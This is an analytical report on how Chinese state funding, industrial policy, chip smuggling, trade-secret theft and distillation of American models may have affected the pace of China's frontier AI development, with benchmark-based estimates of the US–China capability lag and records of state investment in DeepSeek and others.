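# How state programmes and industrial espionage affect the pace of frontier AI development in China

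## What the Chinese state does, what is taken from abroad, and how either could change the pace

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose capabilities are at or near the best in the world at the time. Most are large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have led since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and Chinese developers are months behind. In March 2026, seven of the 28 highest-scoring language models on an index by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis came from Chinese developers, according to Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026).

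Some observers credit this pace to the Chinese state, which has treated AI as a national priority since 2017. Others credit technology that Chinese companies took or copied from American ones. Chinese engineers may also simply be good at the work. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, called these engineers genuinely innovative in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026). She warned against making policy on the assumption that their advances rest on theft alone.

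Claims that state support, or foreign technology to which they had no right, sped up Chinese developers are causal. They depend on how long the developers would have needed without that help, a counterfactual that nobody can observe. Suppose an American company releases a model in January and a Chinese developer matches it in September, having trained partly on the American model's answers. The lag is eight months. If the developer would otherwise have matched the model in November, the copying saved two months. If it would have done so in September anyway, the copying saved no time. Proof that an official paid a subsidy or that an engineer took a file therefore doesn't establish how many months were saved.

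Any estimate of how much state funding or copying changed the pace also has to account for what would have replaced it. If the state had invested nothing, private investors might have paid instead. The Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, notes in a study that government venture funds reached inland regions where private capital was absent, while private funds clustered on the coast. State money probably made the most difference where private money was scarce, and the leading model developers do not work in those places. Copying has substitutes too, since a developer shut out of one American model can train on the outputs of another, or of a model that its maker has released openly.

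### What goes into a model

Toner lists three inputs: algorithms, data and hardware. Developers need the computing power of specialised chips, known as compute, to run experiments, train models and run the finished model. In training, the chips repeatedly pass text through the model, measure how far its predictions miss, and slightly adjust its internal numbers. The data include collections of several trillion words, examples written by hand by experts, rankings of competing answers, and text generated by other models.

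Algorithms are the design of a model and the method for training it. Companies publish some of them and keep others as algorithmic secrets. Toner says that such a secret is often only a few sentences long and that researchers frequently take it with them when they change employers. Researchers are therefore best counted as a fourth input. They choose the experiments and work out why training runs fail, and much of what they know is not written down.

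Training produces a file of numbers, the model weights, which is probably several terabytes for a leading model. Anyone who copies the file gets the model's capability without the team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that training costs.

### The developers

Seven Chinese companies recur in the evidence. Two of them, Alibaba and ByteDance, are large technology groups. Alibaba, a listed e-commerce and cloud company based in Hangzhou, makes the Qwen models and designs its own AI chips. ByteDance, the privately held owner of TikTok, makes the Doubao models.

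The other five are specialist firms. DeepSeek, also in Hangzhou, is an offshoot of the hedge fund High-Flyer. Its R1 model, released in January 2025, was the first Chinese model that many foreigners regarded as a frontier model. Moonshot, which makes Kimi, and Z.AI, formerly Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, are in Beijing. MiniMax and StepFun are in Shanghai. Z.AI and MiniMax went public around the turn of 2026, and the analyst Paul Triolo wrote that he expected Moonshot to follow in *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), DigiChina's collection of short comments by specialists.

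None of the seven is a state-owned enterprise, but the state still has power over them and can hinder as well as help. According to press reports collected by the Carnegie Endowment, after DeepSeek released R1, provincial authorities began to screen its prospective investors and told headhunters to stop recruiting its staff, and some employees surrendered their passports. DeepSeek was small and unknown until shortly before then, so it is hard to describe as a creation of the state, though it may well have drawn on state-funded universities and other indirect support.

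### Policy since 2017

The *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, issued in 2017 by China's cabinet, the State Council, set three targets. China was to match the advanced level of AI worldwide by 2020, lead the world in some areas of AI by 2025, and be the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan acknowledged that the country lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. It also stipulated that the market should dominate and that companies should choose their own technical approach.

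The 2017 plan did not lead steadily to the models of 2025. Language models had no part in the plan. According to the Carnegie Endowment study, Chinese leaders of the time thought of AI as computer vision, speech recognition and industrial automation, and Chinese firms did well in those fields. But China was behind when ChatGPT appeared, despite five years of planning and heavy investment. Regulators had also spent 2020 to 2022 disciplining the large technology companies. In April 2023 they drafted rules for generative AI that would have made developers guarantee the truth and accuracy of all training data and outputs, but they softened the rules by July after scholars and companies objected.

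In August 2025, China's State Council issued *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called the "AI+" opinions. Its best-known targets are for adoption, with smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) to pass 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. In a later part on supply, the State Council promises support for research on model design and more efficient training, for datasets, for AI chips and very large computing clusters, for open-source projects, and for long-term capital.

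The legislature passed the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, on 12 March 2026. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, writing in DigiChina's collection, counted 52 mentions of AI in it, up from six in the 2021 plan. The new plan provides for government purchases of computing services and for coordinated work on models, chips, cloud services and applications. Such measures can speed up some inputs to AI development more than others. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argued in the same collection that advanced chipmaking is now an engineering problem that the state can do little more to speed up, but that direct intervention can help pool the country's scattered computing centres.

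### General AI or diffusion

Analysts disagree about what Beijing wants from its AI programmes. The leading American companies say openly that they are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI as capable as human experts across a wide range of fields. In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, written for the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington, Matthew Johnson (2025) argues that the Party is trying to build it too. He traces this aim from the 2017 plan, through Politburo study sessions in 2018 and April 2025, to the "AI+" opinions. He says local governments tested the idea first. The city of Beijing backed an institute for general AI in 2020 and issued measures to promote general AI in 2023, and Anhui and Shanghai followed with their own programmes. Johnson accepts that officials also want AI to spread through the economy,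 and he sees this and frontier research as two parts of one strategy, each supporting the other.

In *Full Stack*, a 2025 paper for the research institute RAND, Chan, Smith and colleagues describe industrial policy that covers every layer from chips to applications and aims for world leadership in AI by 2030. They expect it to speed up Chinese progress, particularly through support for research, talent and subsidised compute. This is a familiar type of industrial policy on a very large scale, and it makes sense whether or not anybody in Beijing believes in AGI. Others go further and dispute Johnson's premise. AEI's *China's AI Strategy* (2025) argues that Chinese policymakers are far more concerned with near-term diffusion. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes developers competing on efficiency, adoption and physical integration, except for the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba,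 who do talk of AGI.

The five-year plan did not settle the matter. It mentions exploring development paths to general AI, according to Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026), and Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) describes this as the first mention of AGI in any consequential national policy document. If that is right, Johnson dated the turn too early. He is also inconsistent, since he quotes a phrase from the 2017 plan that contains the Chinese term for general AI but later writes that the policy of 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using the name. The term itself is part of the difficulty. Johanna Costigan points out in DigiChina's collection that it translates as "general-purpose" AI and carries less of the American idea of a humanlike mind. She adds that the government's annual work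 report for 2026 did not mention AGI. Caixin's commentator found the plan's tone remarkably subdued on AI, while MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) highlighted its pledge of "extraordinary measures".

Johnson shows that the vocabulary of general AI has spread through Chinese policy, but not that money and compute have gone to a few very large training runs, as would be expected if the state were racing for AGI. The percentages in the "AI+" opinions are adoption targets, and officials tend to work towards the figures their superiors judge them by. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* may give the most accurate description, which is that the central government supports several paths at once rather than choosing one. Whether the state is aiming for AGI or wide adoption affects the pace of frontier models mainly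 through how compute is divided between training and use. Chips, data centres and trained engineers serve either aim, but a state focused on adoption helps developers largely by creating customers, and serving those customers uses some of the scarce compute.

### How technology crosses the border

Transfer means any flow of foreign technology that speeds up a follower, and much of it is lawful. Chinese researchers read the papers that foreign laboratories publish and build on models whose makers have released the weights. Scientists return from abroad. Song-Chun Zhu, who directs Beijing's institute for general AI, came back from the University of California, Los Angeles. Companies stockpiled chips before the American export controls of October 2022, and they buy the chips that the controls allow. Nvidia designed new chips to fit the limits. Firms and individuals do most of this, and the state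 sometimes pays for it.

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model large numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Google distils its own large Gemini models to produce the cheaper Flash versions, and academics use the technique routinely. It is contested when a competitor does it in breach of the provider's terms of use. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all reported such use by Chinese firms. Anthropic, whose report is the most detailed, names DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax and counts over 16 million exchanges through more than 24,000 accounts. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, so the figures are one party's claim, but Toner considers the evidence strong that Chinese companies distil American models. She describes this as a breach of contract and leaves open whether it might also count as taking trade secrets by improper means. She thinks distillation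 is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers can follow so quickly, and says that public information does not show how much it contributes.

Criminal transfer takes two forms that work differently. The first is trade-secret theft by insiders or intruders. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of taking confidential files that largely concerned Google's AI chips. An intruder read OpenAI's internal messages in 2023, and in April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, a company that supplies training data to American laboratories. Toner cites all three cases but does not attribute the OpenAI and Mercor intrusions to China or trace any of the stolen material to a Chinese model. A thief may act for himself, a company or a state, and a court can often establish that a theft occurred without determining who was meant to benefit.

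Chip smugglers buy controlled chips and resell them in China, often at high prices, in breach of American export law. A stolen method can be reused at no extra cost, but each smuggled chip adds a fixed amount of compute, so adding more means smuggling more chips. Renting chips in a foreign data centre may or may not be lawful, depending on the rules at the time.

The question about technology that Chinese developers had no right to covers only the contested and criminal routes. Without those routes, developers would still have papers, open models, returning scientists and permitted chips, which would continue to shorten China's lag. Legal status is also a poor guide to how much a route helps, since a published paper may save a follower more time than a stolen file.

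### Own pace and transfer

A developer's own pace is how fast it would advance with nothing coming in from abroad, as a share of the frontier's speed. At 80%, it would fall behind by a fifth of a month every month, or 2.4 months a year. A lag that holds steady for years therefore has at least two possible explanations: the developer may be keeping up with the leaders on its own, or it may be slower and make up the difference each year with foreign technology. Test scores would look the same in both cases, but if the flow from abroad stopped, the lag would soon grow in the second case and not in the first.

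State support for researchers, laboratories and domestic chips is meant to speed up China's own AI development, and its benefit grows for as long as the higher speed lasts. A single theft of model weights would move a lagging developer forward once, but its gap with the frontier would then widen again if it progressed more slowly than the leaders. Taking technology from abroad has a lasting effect only if it continues or if the recipients learn enough from it to work faster by themselves.

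Learning of that kind requires absorptive capacity, which is the skill, equipment and tacit knowledge needed to use other people's technology. Toner gives the example of stolen AI chip designs, which are of little use to anyone without access to a leading-edge factory. The Taiwanese company TSMC runs most of those factories. Distillation also requires absorptive capacity, because it can replace or shorten some phases of training but cannot supply a whole model. A state that pays for engineers and computing centres may therefore increase what its companies gain from foreign technology without stealing anything itself.

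State support and technology transfer from abroad can also displace each other. A company that obtains good training data from a rival's model has less reason to pay for its own. Procurement rules that favour Chinese hardware draw developers away from foreign chips that may be better. The researcher Charles Sun reports in DigiChina's collection that Z.AI adapted its models to Huawei's and Cambricon's processors because public contracts all but require it. Chinese authorities have also told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, which protects Chinese secrets but cuts off a lawful way of learning from others.

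These interactions make it risky to add up separate estimates. Suppose state-funded compute and distillation together save a developer six months. If each would save only one month without the other, removing either would set the developer back five months, and an analyst who added the two effects would estimate a total saving of ten months. If each could largely substitute for the other and would save five months alone, removing either would set the developer back only one month, and the same analyst would estimate a total saving of two.

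## Comparisons of Chinese and American model capability over time

To estimate how many months subsidies or copying saved, analysts first need to know how far Chinese models lag behind American ones, and they disagree about that too. For the summer of 2026 alone, published estimates put Chinese models anywhere from six weeks to eleven months behind. The estimates differ mostly because analysts define the lag differently and use different tests.

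### Turning test scores into months

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks used to score models. The simplest way to measure a lag is to pick a score and compare the dates when the first American and first Chinese models reached it. But a benchmark stops distinguishing between the best models once they answer nearly everything correctly, because even a large difference in ability then barely changes the score.

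Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI progress, gets round this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines dozens of benchmarks into one score per model. Each AI model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, which expresses how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score, as a share of full marks, is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

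so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all the values of C, D and a together, choosing those that best fit the recorded scores. Models need not have taken the same tests if there is enough overlap, and each must have at least four results. The units are arbitrary: Epoch set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Epoch AI intends ten points to mean the same step in capability anywhere on the scale. When the index came out, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task that a model could complete, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR.

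For each day since 2023, Epoch takes the best Chinese model and calculates how long it has been since the leading American model was no better, counting scores within one point of each other as equal. This lag averages seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. Chinese developers took longest to surpass GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024. The lag grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears, then drops at once. A single reading therefore understates the typical lag if taken just after a major Chinese release and overstates it if taken just before.

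Even when the scores are settled, the estimated lag depends on which American model is used for comparison. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, has an ECI of 151.6 in a later table by Epoch AI. That is higher than GPT-5 (150.0), which was eight months old when Kimi K2.6 was released, but lower than Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which was five months old. An analyst can defend a lag of either eight or five months, or fit a line through the American scores to get an estimate in between.

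### The gap since 2023

In October 2026 the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American policy institute, read the gap off Epoch's chart at six dates. Its *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* gives a gap of about 26 points in September 2023, down to about three by January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and back up to about nine by November 2025. The table below adds dates that SCSP left out. Its first and last rows use SCSP's figures, and the others come from Epoch's tables.

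| Date | American model (ECI) | Chinese model (ECI) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | o1 (142) | DeepSeek-R1 (139) | 3 |
| April 2025 | o3 (147) | DeepSeek-R1 (139) | 7 |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 (147) | Qwen3 Thinking (145) | 2 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (154) | Qwen3-Max (145) | 9 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro (159) | Kimi K2.6 (152) | 8 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (163) | Kimi K3 (158) | 5 |

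The gap between American and Chinese models fluctuated through 2025. OpenAI's o3 reopened it in April, Alibaba nearly closed it in late July, and GPT-5 opened it again thirteen days later. Chinese scores then stayed flat, with models released by Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek between September and December all scoring about 145. Because so few releases set the record on either side, a single launch can move the gap by several points.

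Converting a gap in points into months requires knowing how fast the frontier is advancing. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen linearly, by 14 points a year, since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) appeared. Measured from April 2024, when Epoch AI detected an acceleration, the rate is about 15 points a year. The five-point gap between Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 therefore equals 4.3 months (5 ÷ 14 × 12), or 4.0 months at the faster rate.

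This calculation assumes that the frontier moved steadily, that Fable 5 lay on the trend line and that both scores are exact. But Epoch AI re-estimates every score as new results come in. An earlier Epoch table gave Fable 5 a score of 161, with a confidence interval from 158 to 169, a range equal to about nine months of progress. Soon after Kimi K3 appeared, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 for it and used 160 for Fable 5 (*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). Both scores later rose by about the same amount, so the gap between the two models is probably more reliable than either score.

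The conversion from points to time fails altogether for 2023. At 14 or 15 points a year, the 26-point gap in September would equal a lag of nearly two years, but when Epoch matched models by date, the lag was never more than 14 months. GPT-4 scored about nine points higher than GPT-3.5, which was less than four months older, so a Chinese model could be far behind in points without being equally far behind in time.

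A lag in capability also differs from the interval between two releases. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, 37 days after Fable 5 came out, but K3 did not match Fable 5, so the 37 days do not measure how far behind it was. Recode China AI's *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up* put Chinese laboratories within three months of the top American models in February 2026, because Z.AI's GLM-5 was aimed at Claude Opus 4.5. GLM-5 did come out less than three months after Opus 4.5, but its ECI was 146.6, compared with 149.9 for Opus 4.5. Its score was closer to that of o3 (147.3), which was ten months old by then.

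Strictly, a lag runs from an American model to the first Chinese model that matches it, so it can be measured only after the match. No Chinese model surpassed o3, released in April 2025, before the end of that year. Kimi K2.5 had done so by late January 2026, more than nine months after o3's release. GLM-5.1 matched GPT-5 in April 2026, after eight months. The lag for American models that no Chinese model has matched yet can only be forecast. By extending the trend in the best Chinese scores, scaling01 projected that they would reach the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, in March 2027, a lag of 11 months with a 90% band from about nine to 14. The same analyst also measured back from Kimi K3 to the American models with the closest scores and found a gap of only 4.4 to 5.3 months.

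### Other yardsticks and the latest readings

Epoch publishes a separate lag for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found an average lag of four months and an average gap of eight points since January 2026, up slightly from the three months Epoch reported in October 2025. The open-weight lag is a fair stand-in for China's because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, but it is imperfect because Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen3-Max private and OpenAI has released an open model. The four-month average comes from matching dates and doesn't convert into the eight-point average, which would be between six and seven months at the usual rate.

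The American government estimates a longer lag. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier, according to Inc. Russia. NIST also found V4 cheaper to use than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. The American government has a stake in the result, but GLM-5.1 also took eight months to match GPT-5 on the ECI. The UK's AI Security Institute has put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months.

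Measurements of the American lead from the autumn of 2026 conflict. On 5 October, Bloomberg Intelligence reported that the lead had shrunk to a record low of 3%, from about 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. The 3% figure compares DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, which scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark, with Anthropic's best model, which scored 83.4, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). Later that autumn, the gap on Artificial Analysis's index was 18 points, with Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* cites an Epoch estimate that GLM-5.3 trailed Claude Opus 5.5 by six to seven months. It also suggests that tighter controls on chip rental and distillation could extend the lag to nine months, but this is a conjecture.

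Some Chinese developers are less confident than Bloomberg's analyst. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) quotes Tang Jie, the founder of Z.AI, as saying that the gap may be "actually widening". He said this before GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out, so his remark does not account for the later narrowing. It carries some weight because a company head has little commercial reason to belittle his own models, but such a warning can also help a company appeal for more chips or state support.

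### Why the measures disagree

The measured lag depends most on the choice of test. For the same model, Kimi K3, scaling01 found a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index and three times as much on the ECI. Artificial Analysis (2026) had ranked Kimi K3 third in the world in July, with 57 points against 60 for Fable 5. Coding and agent tasks, in which Chinese developers are strong, make up 58% of that index by scaling01's count. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old. Moonshot's announcement listed 35 benchmarks, of which 24 were for vision or agents and none were for long documents, cybersecurity or advanced mathematics. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 and Fable 5 on 12.

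Percentage gaps can also confuse, because they measure differences in score rather than time. Caixin Global (2026) reported "near parity" based on a 2.7% gap between the top models in Stanford University's AI Index. When models score close to a test's maximum, a gap of a few per cent can hide a large difference in capability. SPAR's *Close, But How Close?*, a study from an AI safety research programme, tracked 447 models through three data sources and found that the gap ranged from 1.4% to 6.8% depending on the metric. Small percentages and impressive launches probably explain much of the talk of China catching up. In June 2026, days after GLM-5.2 drew praise for matching Opus 4.8 at agent tasks, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that the dispute was no longer over whether China was catching up but over how quickly. Qian, in *Why the US May Never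 Feel Comfortable Pacing*, objects that general evaluations over the previous year had consistently put Chinese models months behind.

Developers can also train towards the tests. Epoch sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, in which case the ECI understates the Chinese lag. There is less evidence that Chinese companies inflate the scores they publish more than American companies do. SPAR compared 194 self-reported scores with independent results for the same model and benchmark, and found that the self-reported scores were five percentage points higher on average. The difference between American and Chinese companies was not statistically significant (p = 0.29). A sample of that size could miss a modest difference, but the result gives no reason to discount Chinese claims more than American ones. Epoch runs many tests itself and draws on independent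 leaderboards to limit the effect of inflated scores.

American companies use models internally before releasing them, so comparing release dates can understate their lead. Anthropic's staff could use a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and Fable 5, which has about the same ECI, became public on 9 June. Counting from February instead of June would add three and a half months to the measured lag of a Chinese model that matches them. Chinese companies also hold back models for testing, so only the difference between the two delays distorts the comparison. scaling01 thinks that American companies test more thoroughly for safety and that this may hide about a month of their lead.

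Artificial Analysis revised its index in the autumn of 2026, adding tests on which Chinese models do worse, including one for how often a model invents facts. Kimi K3's score of 57 in July is therefore not comparable with its successor's 47. Part of the 18-point gap is due to the revision, and part to better American models. No index establishes how useful a model is. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two American models at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

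### Reading causes from the dates

Comparing this series with the dates of policies and espionage accusations cannot establish what caused the gap to change. The American export controls of October 2022 came three months before the ECI data begin, so there is no earlier trend to compare with. The gap then fell from 26 points to three while the controls were in force. The scores are consistent with the controls having failed, but the gap might also have closed faster without them, or stockpiled chips might have delayed their effect.

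R1 raises the same difficulty. DeepSeek released it four months after OpenAI showed that reasoning models worked, and *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that several laboratories followed OpenAI within months, some with far less compute. DeepSeek may have reconstructed the method from public hints, trained on the outputs of American models, invented much of the method itself, or done all three. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) says the simplest explanation for Z.AI's later results is that the company is very good at what it does. SCSP argues for stronger protection against distillation, but also warns that convergence does not establish causation and that benchmark data cannot separate gains from Chinese engineering and gains from distillation.

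Anthropic published its first detailed account of distillation by Chinese companies in February 2026. Each campaign began before then, but outsiders do not know when. scaling01 tried to infer a starting date from the scores and noticed that Chinese developers had been improving faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since some time between August and October 2025. On the ECI, however, Chinese scores were flat in those months and the gap grew. scaling01 does not trust the estimate and lists other possible reasons for the acceleration: catching up is easier than leading, developers may have trained for the index, and the two fastest Chinese companies may have been lucky.

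The commentary of autumn 2026 has the same weakness. Bloomberg's analyst attributed a narrowing gap to Chinese expertise and better use of domestic chips. Tom's Hardware attributed a widening gap to the loss of rented chips and new defences against distillation. Even if the gap did widen, the two restrictions tightened at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. Anthropic also released a stronger model, which could have widened the gap without any change in China. Epoch's newsletter suggests, as a weak guess, that the long-run average lag has not changed much because the difference in compute between the two countries has not changed much either.

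The Chinese state first took a stake in DeepSeek after R1, and the government uses of DeepSeek's models that SCSP documents cluster in 2025 and 2026, also after R1. Neither can have caused the gap between Chinese and American models to narrow in January 2025. The state could still have supported DeepSeek indirectly before R1.

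## Records of state funding, laboratories and regulation

Chinese ministries announce their funds, cities publish the terms of their subsidies, and companies must register new shareholders. Outsiders can use these records to work out who received state money and roughly when. Much of it went to chips, data centres, robots and small firms that use AI. DeepSeek, the best-documented of the leading model developers, had no disclosed state shareholder until June 2026, long after it released the models that made it famous.

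### Investment funds

The state invests mainly through government guidance funds, which buy shares in companies in favoured industries. Wang, in *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, puts the capital committed to them by the end of 2024 at 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion). This total measures commitments rather than money paid in, and it falls to 6.44 trillion yuan if infrastructure funds are excluded. Nearly a quarter of the funds' capital between 2000 and 2023 went to "AI-related" firms, a category much broader than language model developers.

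In January 2025 the industry and finance ministries set up the National AI Industry Investment Fund with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion). It backs young companies along the whole supply chain, from computing power and data to robots and self-driving vehicles. American Affairs reports that provinces usually have to commit their own money to get a share of national capital, and that Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan of funding for the sector in the same month. Less than a year later the government launched a venture capital fund of 100 billion yuan, whose regional branches have since signed more than 25 deals in AI, chips, quantum technology, biopharmaceuticals and other fields.

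The Berlin research institute MERICS finds that the state concentrates its support on the lower layers of the AI industry, such as chips. The latest phase of the national chip fund alone is nearly six times the size of the AI fund. Provinces and cities also set up funds for humanoid robots after the industry ministry published guidelines on them in November 2023. Start-ups in robotics and related fields raised about 50 billion yuan from all sources in the first nine months of 2025, about as much as DeepSeek alone raised in June 2026.

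Guidance funds can nominally wait 15 to 20 years for a return, but Wang concludes that this horizon has often shrunk to three to five years by the time the money reaches a company. National money passes through regional funds to smaller funds, usually run by private venture firms, and each layer adds conditions. Local officials change posts every three to five years and want results before they leave. More than 80% of Chinese venture and private-equity deals oblige the company to buy back the investor's shares if it misses a target such as a listing date, and about two-thirds of the time the founder is personally liable. Such terms suit a robot maker with a product to sell better than a laboratory that plans to do years of research without a profit.

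State investors provided 82% of new contributions to Chinese venture funds in 2024, when fundraising fell to its lowest level in almost a decade. The percentage overstates what the state added, because the state had driven some of the private money away. Financial rules of 2018 restricted the wealth-management products that had been the largest domestic source of private venture capital, and the campaign against internet companies then closed off routes to a stock market listing. Foreign investors took part in 54.8% of Chinese venture investment by value in 2018 and in about 20% in 2023. American policy contributed to this decline, but President Biden's order restricting investment in Chinese AI can't account for most of it, because he issued the order only in August 2023 and it took effect in January 2025.

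Wang believes that state capital pushed parts of the AI industry further than they would otherwise have gone, but the same article argues that a shortage of funding is not what holds Chinese AI companies back. If so, another billion yuan from a guidance fund would do little to speed up frontier model development unless it bought something scarce.

### Subsidised computing power and electricity

Cities subsidise compute directly. A company applies for a voucher, rents time at a data centre and gets part of the bill back. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central planning agency, encouraged the practice in December 2023. At least 17 cities have promised vouchers, according to PYMNTS's *China Offers ‘Computing Vouchers’ to Small AI Startups*. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) puts Beijing's commitment at 100 million yuan a year.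 Shenzhen has committed 500 million yuan and will cover up to half of a company's compute costs.

These sums are small next to the cost of a frontier model. *From Vouchers to Visas* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2025) puts a typical voucher at $140,000 to $200,000, with a ceiling of 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province. Qian and colleagues cite an estimate of over $100 million to train a GPT-4-scale model. Beijing's annual voucher budget, about $14 million, would pay for roughly a seventh of one such run. *From Vouchers to Visas* concludes that the vouchers can support small, specialised models or a start-up's running costs, but were never meant to finance large general-purpose models.

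Vouchers also don't increase the number of chips. If the supply is fixed, a subsidy to one company mostly lets it outbid another, and some of the money goes to whoever owns the chips. OODA Loop's *China offers AI computing vouchers to its underpowered start-ups* relays a report in which an analyst likewise said that vouchers make compute cheaper to rent but leave it as scarce as before. In the same report, two employees of Alibaba's cloud business said it had given most of its advanced chips to other parts of the Alibaba group. A lower price would be little help to its start-up customers if it had no chips left to rent to them.

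The only formal analysis of these subsidies concerns a different group of firms. Qian and colleagues model one provider of a large model and two competing companies that fine-tune it, that is, train it further on their own data for a special purpose. In the model, a compute subsidy leaves consumers better off only if compute and data preparation are already fairly cheap, and it may begin to work as chips improve and costs fall. The analysis measures the benefit to consumers, not how fast the provider improves its next model, but it suggests that the subsidies are poorly timed when chips are expensive.

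Some local schemes pay more for applying AI than for research. Hangzhou pays a developer 1 million yuan for releasing a model openly and 5 million yuan for a product with applications in manufacturing or heavy industry, according to American Affairs. Many cities issue "model vouchers", which companies use to buy access to models registered with the internet regulator.

The central government's largest contribution is to data centres and their power supply. Under the "Eastern Data, Western Computing" programme, the NDRC has planned eight computing hubs and ten clusters of data centres, many of them in western provinces, where land and electricity are cheaper. In principle, a company in Shanghai can train a model in Inner Mongolia. In a study of the national computing network linked to the programme, MERICS dates the project to 2021 and considers it an underexplored part of China's push for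 self-reliance in AI.

Local governments and companies went beyond the plan, proposing more than 500 data centre projects in 2023 and 2024, many of them outside the west. Wang reports that many facilities have since stood idle or run at 20% to 30% of capacity, and that more than 100 projects have been scrapped. Data centres can sit idle during a chip shortage because a frontier training run needs thousands of good chips joined by very fast connections in one place, and a few hundred older chips in each of many cities are no substitute. Cheap electricity lowers the cost of running chips a developer already has.

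In RAND's "Full Stack", Chan and colleagues attribute most of the growth of Chinese AI to innovation at private technology firms. They say that state support has made an already strong sector more competitive, mainly by providing talent and capital, but they count the inefficient allocation of chips among companies as waste. They also describe a conflict that money doesn't remove. Because export controls limit compute, a company can either use it to improve its models now or spend effort on becoming less dependent on foreign suppliers. They forecast that China will remain at least a close second. These are careful judgements by specialists, but they don't include an estimate of how much slower the private firms would have been without state support.

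Writers who focus on companies give the state less credit. War on the Rocks, an American magazine on defence and foreign policy, argues that market forces drive Chinese AI as much as state direction does, and points to price wars that have wiped out margins across the industry. The effects of state and market are hard to separate. By mid-2023 China had at least 130 large language models, about 40% of the world's total, because founders and investors rushed into a field that the government favoured and ChatGPT had made fashionable. Baidu's chief executive called the result a significant waste of resources, especially computing power. But the same competition cut the price of using a model by more than 90%, and the surviving companies are now among the strongest in the world.

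### DeepSeek's money

Liang Wenfeng, a founder of the hedge fund High-Flyer, set up DeepSeek in 2023, financed it from the fund's profits and took no outside investment for three years. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, R1 in January 2025 and V4 in April 2026. R1 is based on V3, a general model. DeepSeek first took external funding after all three releases, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time at a $50 billion valuation*.

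That round closed in June 2026 and raised about 50 billion yuan. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reported that the largest investor was Liang himself, with around 20 billion yuan. Observers had expected the national chip fund to lead the round. The National AI Industry Investment Fund put in about 980 million yuan but got better terms than anyone else. According to The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*, the AI fund bought shares in DeepSeek directly and kept its voting rights, while other investors had to join a partnership that Liang manages, without votes and with their money locked up for five years. The details come from The Information, an American technology publication, and Reuters could not immediately confirm them.

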